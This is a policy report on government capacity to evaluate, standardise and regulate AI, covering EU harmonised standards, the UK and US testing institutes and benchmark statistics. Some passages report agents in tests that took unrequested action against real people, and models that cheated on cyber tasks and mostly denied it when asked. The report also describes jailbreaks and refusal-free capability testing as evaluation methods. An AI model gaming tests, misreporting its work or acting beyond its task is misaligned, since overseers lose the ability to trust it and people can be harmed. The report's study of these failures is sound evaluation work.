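# Government technical capacity for AI: measuring systems, hiring experts and writing enforceable standards

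## What technical capacity is, and how AI standards come to be written

Technical capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's ability to measure AI systems, employ people who understand them, and write technical rules it can enforce. It became a practical concern in 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up a public institute to test advanced AI models. It has grown more pressing since the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

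Political scientists have long studied the broader idea of state capacity, which is a government's ability to accomplish its policy goals. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Hanson and Sigman identified three core dimensions: extractive (raising revenue), coercive (keeping order and defending territory) and administrative (carrying out policy). They expected the three to support one another, since officials need salaries and tax offices need officials. They also treated capacity as something that can't be observed directly, and estimated it from many visible indicators. Technical capacity belongs mostly to the administrative dimension and is just as hard to see from outside. A rich state with an excellent tax office may have nobody who can test a language model, and the gap may go unnoticed until a minister asks for a test.

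Researchers define technical capacity differently. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) analyses AI institutions by purpose, geography and capacity, and uses capacity to mean infrastructure and people. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on tools. It lists six capacities, including assessment (evaluating systems), verification (checking developers' claims about them) and operationalisation (turning legal requirements and policy goals into concrete procedures or standards). It finds that decision-makers often lack both the information to judge whether to intervene and the tools to carry out an intervention. For example, policymakers in several governments took up watermarking, which places hidden signals in AI-generated content, while it was unclear whether existing methods could deliver what they wanted. This report's definition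 combines the focus on tools, which covers measuring systems and writing standards, with the focus on people, which covers hiring experts.

### Why the three abilities need each other

Suppose a country's labour ministry wants to regulate software that ranks job applications. Ministers suspect it rejects qualified people over fifty more often than equally qualified younger ones.

Suppose the ministry can hire and draft but cannot measure. It writes a clear rule that the rejection rates of qualified applicants in the two age groups may differ by no more than two percentage points. A vendor reports a difference of one point, calculated on applications it picked itself. The ministry's experts think the sample looks odd, but they have no test data of their own and no access to the software, so the ministry accepts the figure without being able to check it.

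A ministry that can measure AI systems and draft rules but cannot keep its staff runs into trouble later. For example, two engineers might build a good test for software that scores CVs. The rule passes, and within a year both engineers have left for better-paid jobs. The next version of the software also scores video interviews. The old test still produces a number, but the number now has little to do with the product, and when a vendor challenges it in court, nobody at the ministry can explain how it was produced.

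Finally, suppose the engineers stay and their test works, but nobody can draft an enforceable rule. A rule is enforceable when an authority can establish a breach with evidence that stands up in court, and can then impose a consequence. The engineers find a gap of nine points, but the law requires only that such software be "appropriately fair". The vendor's lawyers argue that nine points is appropriate because human recruiters did worse. The judge has no threshold to apply, so the ministry loses despite its evidence.

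### Institutions and instruments

Four kinds of organisation do parts of this work. A measurement institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a public body that mainly develops and runs tests and publishes methods, whether or not it has legal powers. A regulator can demand information, order changes and impose penalties. The European Commission's AI Office has this role for the most general AI models in the EU. A standards body, usually private or mixed, has committees of experts who draft and approve standards, but it does not inspect anyone. A private evaluator is a company or non-profit that tests systems under contract or by agreement with a developer, and it normally sees only what the client or developer lets it see.

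Real organisations can fall into more than one of these categories. Stix sorted possible institutions by role (coordinator, analyser, developer, investigator) and allowed for hybrids, but warned that institutions are difficult to change once they exist. A government that starts with a measurement institute and later wants a regulator may therefore need a second organisation, or a new law for the first.

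The documents and tests that these bodies produce are just as easy to confuse.

| Term | What it is | Does it bind anyone? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold | No, it yields evidence | The ministry's test of ranking software |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that scores of different systems are comparable | No | A set of exam questions put to every new model |
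| Guideline | Advice on good practice | No | The US AI Risk Management Framework |
| Standard | A written technical specification of a requirement, method or process | Only if a law or contract makes it binding | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation |
| Code of practice | A set of commitments that spell out how firms can meet a broader legal duty | Voluntary, though the duty behind it may bind | The EU code for general-purpose AI models |
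| Regulation | Law | Yes | The AI Act |

An evaluation may include benchmarks. It can also include open-ended attempts to break a system's safeguards, which don't follow a fixed list of questions.

Codes of practice sit awkwardly between advice and law, as the EU's code for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products) shows. The code consists of commitments, each divided into measures. Measure 8.1, for instance, has providers allocate four responsibilities for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting the commitment that contains this measure, with a legal analysis and a detailed checklist. Even a fairly specific text left firms and officials with much to interpret.

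### The bodies that write AI standards

Four names recur throughout the subject:

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of a joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the committee that two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021 to write AI standards, among them those for the AI Act.
- IEEE is an international association of engineers that also publishes technical standards.
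- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a measurement institute in the US Department of Commerce and the parent of the US centre for AI standards, known in January 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Despite its name, NIST publishes guidance and frameworks. *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary, though Congress ordered it by statute. The European and international committees share a good deal of material. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* explains that JTC 21 adopts international standards, including those of SC 42, where they fit. They do not always fit, and the first standard for the AI Act was one such case.

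### From a committee draft to a binding duty

A committee of volunteers and paid delegates drafts a standard, which nobody has to follow at first. It gains force only when a law refers to it, a public buyer demands it, or a private contract includes it.

The EU has the most elaborate version of the legal route. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission, the EU's executive, has requested and then cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Anyone who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the law treats their product as meeting the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of proving that the product does not comply. Following a code of practice does not give this presumption.

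The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023 and revised the request in 2025. The request lists ten areas, from risk management and human oversight to cybersecurity. The first standard to complete the process is EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of AI systems. It concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, whose providers must run a quality management system under Article 17 of the AI Act. The Commission examined an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, but ruled it out because its idea of "risk" and its overall purpose differed from those of the law. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, therefore had to write a new one.

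Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its staff were registered as observers on the committee, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit. They explain the law and point out problems early, but have no vote and take no part in drafting. The Commission also described standardisation as "private, independently operating", market-driven and consensus-based.

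Once drafted, a standard goes to a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment, and then to a formal vote. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it a harmonised standard, but it was still an ordinary voluntary document because the Commission had not yet assessed it.

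That assessment is the main public checkpoint in the process. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it would rely on its own experts, using a checklist that covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had tried the checklist on all the drafts then in progress and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it. Parliament and member states can object after citation. The Commission may not rewrite the technical content, but it can issue its own "common specifications" in place of a missing or deficient standard. In early 2026 it had no plans to do so.

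EN 18286 passed. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published a Commission decision, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The process took about three years from first request to citation.

Firms still don't have to use EN 18286. A provider may meet the duty in Article 17 another way, but must then show that it complies without the help of the presumption. The duty also does not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than the original. Late standards were part of the reason. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, concludes that delays in preparing standards and in setting up national arrangements for checking compliance had together made the burden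 on firms heavier than expected. To catch up, the standards bodies' technical boards had asked in October 2025 for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that private bodies were writing rules with legal effect behind closed doors and that large companies dominated the work. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the case and concluded that the Commission's review is substantive, but called for more openness from the standards bodies (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

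Public procurement is a quicker route, since a government can set conditions for what it buys without regulating everyone else. In July 2025 the White House ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can ignore the order if they are willing to lose federal customers. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, developers can satisfy the neutrality requirement by releasing certain information, such as their own evaluations. How useful this evidence is depends on whether anyone at the purchasing agency can assess it critically. An agency could also write a technical standard into its purchasing terms.

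A private contract can also make a voluntary standard binding between two parties, with no government involved. A hospital group might require its software supplier to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. If the certificate lapses, the group can end the contract or sue.

### Conformity assessment

However a standard gets its force, someone has to establish that a product or firm meets it. Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking this and declaring the result. It may be done by the provider itself, a customer or an independent body. In EU law, an independent body officially authorised to do this is called a "notified body".

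An assessment under EN 18286 differs from an evaluation because it examines a company's governance, its documentation and its control over a system's life cycle, and the assessor can do much of that by reading files and interviewing staff. A company could pass while its ranking software still rejected too many applicants over fifty. To catch that, the assessor would need a standard that limits errors, a test that measures them, and enough skill to notice when the test no longer suits the product. The invented ministry lacked each of these in turn, and a government without them has to rely on whoever has them, often the industry it regulates. This reasoning supports the broader claim, still to be tested, that public technical capacity decides whether public or private actors shape AI standards.

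## How a public institute measures an AI system

The invented ministry had no staff who could test a product themselves. A measurement institute does that work, and running the test is only a small part of it. Staff have to get access to the system, decide which property to measure, build tasks, set the system up to perform as well as it can, score the results, estimate the score's uncertainty, and explain the result to people who will act on it.

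CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful example because it documents nearly all of these steps. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a language model, on 16 June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. The US centre, then called CAISI, dated its report 8 July, about three weeks later.

### From access to report

A public institute can easily get access to a model with open weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers under its own control. It did not use Z.ai's paid service, where the company could have seen the questions or changed the model between runs. For closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, an institute needs an agreement. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, CAISI's agreements with leading developers give it access before and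 after release and waive the terms of service, so that staff may attack a model's safeguards without breaking a contract.

Institutes measure a model less well when they have only partial access to it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the two institutes tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI before its weights were public. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models.

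The institute must next decide what to measure, because capability and safeguards need different set-ups. CAISI measured safeguards on the versions that the public gets, but it measured capability on versions of the closed US models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, since a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. An official who assumes that a capability score shows what any customer can do with the model will therefore overestimate the danger.

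Someone then has to build tasks that stand in for the property. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then has to build the most powerful attack it can. Some tasks are much bigger, such as a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into from start to finish. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its hardest range, Zero Energy, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

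Tests of dangerous abilities also need containment. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that, in a small number of test runs, AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening limits on internet access and setting up live monitoring.

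A low score can come from a weak model or a poor set-up, so evaluators work hard on "elicitation", which means getting a model's best performance. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends and a standard agent program that lets a model use tools over many steps. It also capped the amount of text each model could process per task, so that no model could gain an advantage by processing more. Scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for those questions. To check that its set-up was correct, CAISI first reproduced two results that Z.ai had published.

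Scoring is simple when a computer can check the answer. PortBench, a non-public CAISI benchmark, has models rewrite software tools in another programming language, and hidden test cases show how much of the new version works. Refusals are harder to score. CAISI had other AI models judge whether each response fully complied with a harmful request, and separately measured how much relevant detail the response contained. "Jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Counting only the compliant answers could therefore have overstated the risk.

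Finally, an institute has to make its results clear to people who won't read the appendix. For each topic, CAISI gave an overall judgement in a sentence or two, followed by its own results, the developer's claims and, where needed, a comment on the difference. Some findings go to a narrower audience of government agencies. According to NIST, CAISI chairs a task force with defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies, which contribute expertise that an AI institute lacks and receive findings for use in their own work.

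The steps differ a good deal in what they demand:

| Step | Skills | Computing power | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Negotiation, contract law, running large models | Servers that can hold the whole model, if the institute has the weights | High for unreleased models |
| Choosing the property | Knowledge of the harm and of the decision officials face | Almost none | Low, unless the threat is classified |
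| Building tasks | Specialists such as hackers or biologists, plus software engineers | Modest, more for simulated networks | High, since leaked tasks lose their value |
| Best performance | Engineers who work with language models daily | Highest, because of long and repeated runs | High when safeguards are off |
| Scoring | Software testing, and specialists to check automatic grades | Modest, more with AI graders | High for answer keys |
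| Uncertainty | Statistics | Extra for repeated runs | Low |
| Reporting | Clear writing, knowledge of policy | None | Public summary, sometimes with restricted detail |

Running the model can cost little. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with the cheapest open one, at list prices. Paying specialists to spend months building a range probably costs far more.

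### How uncertain a score is

Suppose a law places extra security duties on any model that can complete at least 65% of a certain kind of hacking task. An institute picks 100 such tasks at random and the model passes 60. For n independent tasks and a pass rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 50% to 70%. The 65% threshold lies inside that interval, so the institute cannot tell whether the model's true pass rate is above or below it.

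Adding tasks narrows the interval, but slowly. With 400 tasks and the same pass rate, the interval is half as wide, from 55.2% to 64.8%, and the limit now falls just outside it. Halving the width again would take 1,600 tasks. Whoever drafts the law has to decide whether the remaining doubt should favour the developer or the public.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, so that, given the model's general ability, passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. In real test sets, this is often false. If the 100 tasks consist of 20 groups of five, and each group relies on the same trick, a model that can use the trick will tend to pass all five. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the 100 tasks provide only as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to between about 43% and 77%. A faulty server or a biased grader can also affect many tasks at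 once. The formula doesn't account for these errors, and adding tasks doesn't remove them.

NIST's February 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the exact questions in a test, while "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions, which is what the imaginary law is about. Running a model many times on the same 100 questions gives a precise measure of its benchmark accuracy, but doesn't show whether another 100 questions would have been harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

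The guidance also uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical technique that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, but their results varied more from question to question on one set, while on the other they more often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

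CAISI uses a simpler, related technique called item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI then rescales abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

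### What recent government tests found

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability. The question is somewhat urgent because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. The comparison used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from work suited to a data analyst to work for specialists with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also a Chinese open model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

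The institute also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Across the 70 tasks, it found the same four-month gap for GLM-5.2 at every level of difficulty, but only eight tasks were at the hardest level. If a model solved four of those eight, the 95% interval would run from about 16% to 84%, so the result at that level is weak evidence. AISI also warned that it had not tuned its set-up for the open models and had probably underestimated them slightly.

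CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model scored 800 points, give or take 28, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On the item response scale, the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the frontier.

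DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with US models only two months older, according to DeepSeek's own figures. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. On public mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which DeepSeek could not have seen, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them to make a Chinese model look bad, but the list may still have happened to suit US models. CAISI also had to estimate part of V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

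So the same model was two months behind by its developer's estimate, five on AISI's short hacking tasks and eight on CAISI's broader set. A minister who quotes one of these figures in a speech should know which abilities it covers.

The joint test of Kimi K3 shows a larger gap. The model scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against step 28.5 for the best US models, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, which shows that it can do so, but that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

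### Whether a score predicts what happens in use

A test can give a precise score and still have low validity. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures, and so predicts how an AI system behaves outside the test.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 openly malicious hacking requests, each a single question, and the model refused most of the time. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where it worked step by step on building an attack and nobody stated a malicious purpose. The 30 questions measured whether the model reacts to malicious wording, which a real attacker can leave out, so the refusals don't show that its safeguards are good.

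Cyber ranges are more realistic, but they are still simpler than real networks. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it includes a route planted for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has initial access. In Zero Energy, AISI left out the planted route and added stronger security controls. But no security team was on watch, and a set-up error gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

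How hard a task is for people is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a model. AISI often measures tasks by how long they take an expert, but it calls such benchmarks "inexact predictors of performance" because models fail at some quick tasks and succeed at some slow ones. In a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found that the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models.

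The most direct way to check validity is to watch people use the system. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) combines ordinary model tests, deliberate attacks and field tests in which people use the system in realistic scenarios, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Field tests are slower than benchmarks and ill-suited to dangerous abilities, because no institute can let a model attack a real power company to check whether a test range was realistic.

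### What physical metrology has and AI testing lacks

National institutes such as NIST have applied metrology, the science of measurement, to physical quantities for over a century. Metrology relies on agreed units, reference materials, traceability and comparisons between laboratories, some of which AI testing also has.

CAISI's scale has no fixed unit like the kilogram, which is the same everywhere. A score of 800 points means something only in relation to the models and benchmarks used to calculate it. Hours of human work are a real unit, but they describe the task directly and the model only indirectly.

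Reference materials are samples with certified properties, which laboratories use to check their instruments. NIST, for example, sells a reference peanut butter for food testing. Public benchmarks and open models can play a similar role, since any laboratory can download the same files. CAISI did something close to a calibration check when it reproduced Z.ai's published results before starting its own tests. Closed models work less well for this because developers can change or retire them.

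A measurement is traceable when an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, links it back to its unit. AI evaluations lack the traceability that a butcher's scale has. NIST says in its account of the ARIA pilot that it is still developing ways to capture and propagate measurement uncertainty.

AI testing has made the most progress in agreement between laboratories. AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using largely different tasks. That is encouraging, though the two institutes cooperate closely and CAISI runs its tests on Inspect, software that AISI created. Repeating a measurement is not yet routine. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment, published on 23 July, gave it 24% on the same benchmark without explaining the change.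 The difference would not affect any conclusion about GLM-5.2, but it would matter if the law set a limit of 23%.

### Face recognition, the fullest long record

NIST says it started measuring automated fingerprint systems in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations. Its face recognition tests began in 2000 as a periodic comparison of vendors and have run continuously since 2017. These tests come closest to what a metrologist would want. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs the developers never see. NIST then publishes the error rates for each product.

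The best-known result is a December 2019 report on demographic differences by the NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka. They tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from visa and immigration applications, border crossings and police mugshots. They needed a sample that large because a good system rarely makes a false positive, a match between two different people. An error that occurs once in 100,000 comparisons will almost never appear in a test of 100.

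False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm. In one-to-one matching, which is used to unlock a phone or check a passport, rates were higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Among US-developed algorithms, rates were highest for American Indians. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data was part of the cause. False negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, varied much less, often by less than a factor of three. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a large database had no detectable gap in false positives.

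Buyers and regulators have since used these results. US Customs and Border Protection, which uses the Japanese company NEC's software at airports, cited the report before Congress in February 2020 because an NEC algorithm was among those without a detectable gap. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, accused IntelliVision of falsely claiming that its software was free of gender and racial bias, and drew on NIST's results in its complaint. Developers advertise their rankings and keep submitting new versions. Because NIST has repeated its tests over many years, it can also measure progress. The share of database searches that failed fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, mostly because of neural networks.

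NIST tests face recognition software on stored photographs, but harm often comes from how people use the software. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a face search on a poor security camera image. A better algorithm might have helped, but officers had also treated the search result as an identification when it was only a lead.

### Tests that age and models that cheat

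Critics of AI testing say its results go out of date almost at once. Their best example is the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as Constantin reported. Forecasts have gone out of date just as quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

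A solved test still provides some information. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the range clearly separated two generations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) treats the result as evidence of a rapid advance since April, which is what a government would want to know. Evaluators can no longer use the range to rank the models that solve it every time, but updating a test can sometimes fix that problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Updating works well for hacking tests, because new flaws appear constantly, and less well for tests that experts have to write from scratch.

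The other objection is that tests can be gamed. Benchmark questions may end up in a model's training data, by design or by accident. To prevent this, NIST tests models on data that developers cannot access, as it does for face recognition. It launched the AI programme in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside researchers can contribute data and receive comparative results in return.

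A model can still cheat when the test data is hidden, for instance by finding a shortcut that earns the points without the work. AISI tested five frontier models for this on cyber tasks, and Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore have to read records of what the model did, as well as its score, and discard successes it didn't earn. This takes skilled staff, and longer tasks produce more records to read.

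Keeping test questions secret also causes problems for governments that want to enforce rules. Outsiders can't check a test they aren't allowed to see. A developer facing a fine over its score will ask for the questions, and the institute will need new ones once the developer has them.

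## Britain's testing institute and the EU's regulator

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't face that problem, because it has no power to fine anyone. It tests models by agreement with the companies that build them, and a bad result has no legal consequence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access from developers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission can fine those that refuse. But the office has a much shorter record of testing models than AISI. Comparing the two shows how much a government can achieve when it lacks legal power or has less expertise.

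### How AISI grew

The AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, under then prime minister Rishi Sunak. It became a permanent body at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park later that year, according to its website. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave several reasons for doing this work inside government. Developers ran their own safety research, but to no common standard. Some tests concern national security and require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. Governments also needed to understand the technology better to regulate it well.

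The point about sensitive knowledge is probably the hardest to dispute. A company can ask its model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it may not know which answers are close to state secrets. The point about regulation looks weaker now, because Britain still has no law for the most advanced models.

Britain's AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers in spring 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It had just published its first test results, which covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own. It had also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and announced an office in San Francisco, close to the leading developers. On 14 February 2025 it changed its name to the AI Security Institute.

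By June 2026 AISI counted more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. Its pay and recruitment rules made this growth possible. The institute had £66 million per financial year, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Some of its research areas cover how people might misuse a model, for example in cyber attacks, and how strong the safeguards against misuse are. Others cover the models themselves: whether they behave as intended (alignment), whether people can keep control of them if they don't (control), and whether they can copy themselves or do AI research unaided (autonomy). Two more areas, human influence and societal resilience, cover effects on the public.

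AISI says it designed itself "like a startup in the government". It is part of a government department and has no founding statute, so ministers could merge it, redirect it or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. At the end of November 2026, its website still listed it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By then the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, worked across the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

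The leadership changed in 2026 too. In June the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. By late November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since 2024, stepped down from that job at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had also been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute a direct way to get its findings to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office said it would appoint a new adviser in due course. Unless that person also works at AISI, the institute will have to rely more on formal channels.

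HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a package of AI measures in the autumn, ahead of the budget update on 28 October. The package included an additional £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new national laboratory on AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million is almost twice AISI's annual budget at the June rate, but its effect depends on how quickly the institute is allowed to spend it. Spread over three years, for instance, it would add £40 million a year and raise the annual budget by about 60%.

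### Access by consent

AISI can ask a developer to hand over a model, its weights or the results of internal tests, to report incidents, or to delay a release, but it cannot require any of these.

Developers have had reasons to agree to testing. It is free, and some of the specialists who do it know things about weapons and cyber defence that no company is allowed to know. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI says these relationships also give it privileged access to how companies develop their models, which is more than a regulator might learn from a formal request.

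The limits of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to a restricted group of users without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the institute had no part in pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The decision caused fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

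The likely reason came out about two weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) draws on reporting by Politico, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy "because they're American companies". Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 would be limited to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones.

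AISI had no legal right to early access, so the decision was left to politicians. Narayan reportedly lobbied for a change, and on 12 October the British government said that the institute would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan expressed confidence about the latest models but added that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

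The episode only partly supports the case for a British law requiring access. The obstacle was a request from the US government, and a British law would have left Anthropic facing conflicting demands from two governments, one of which has far more influence over it. A law would help more if the company itself were reluctant to give access and wanted to keep selling in Britain. The dispute also shows that expertise did not protect AISI, which by Bloomberg's account was the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. It lost access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

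### Whether the institute still fits its purpose

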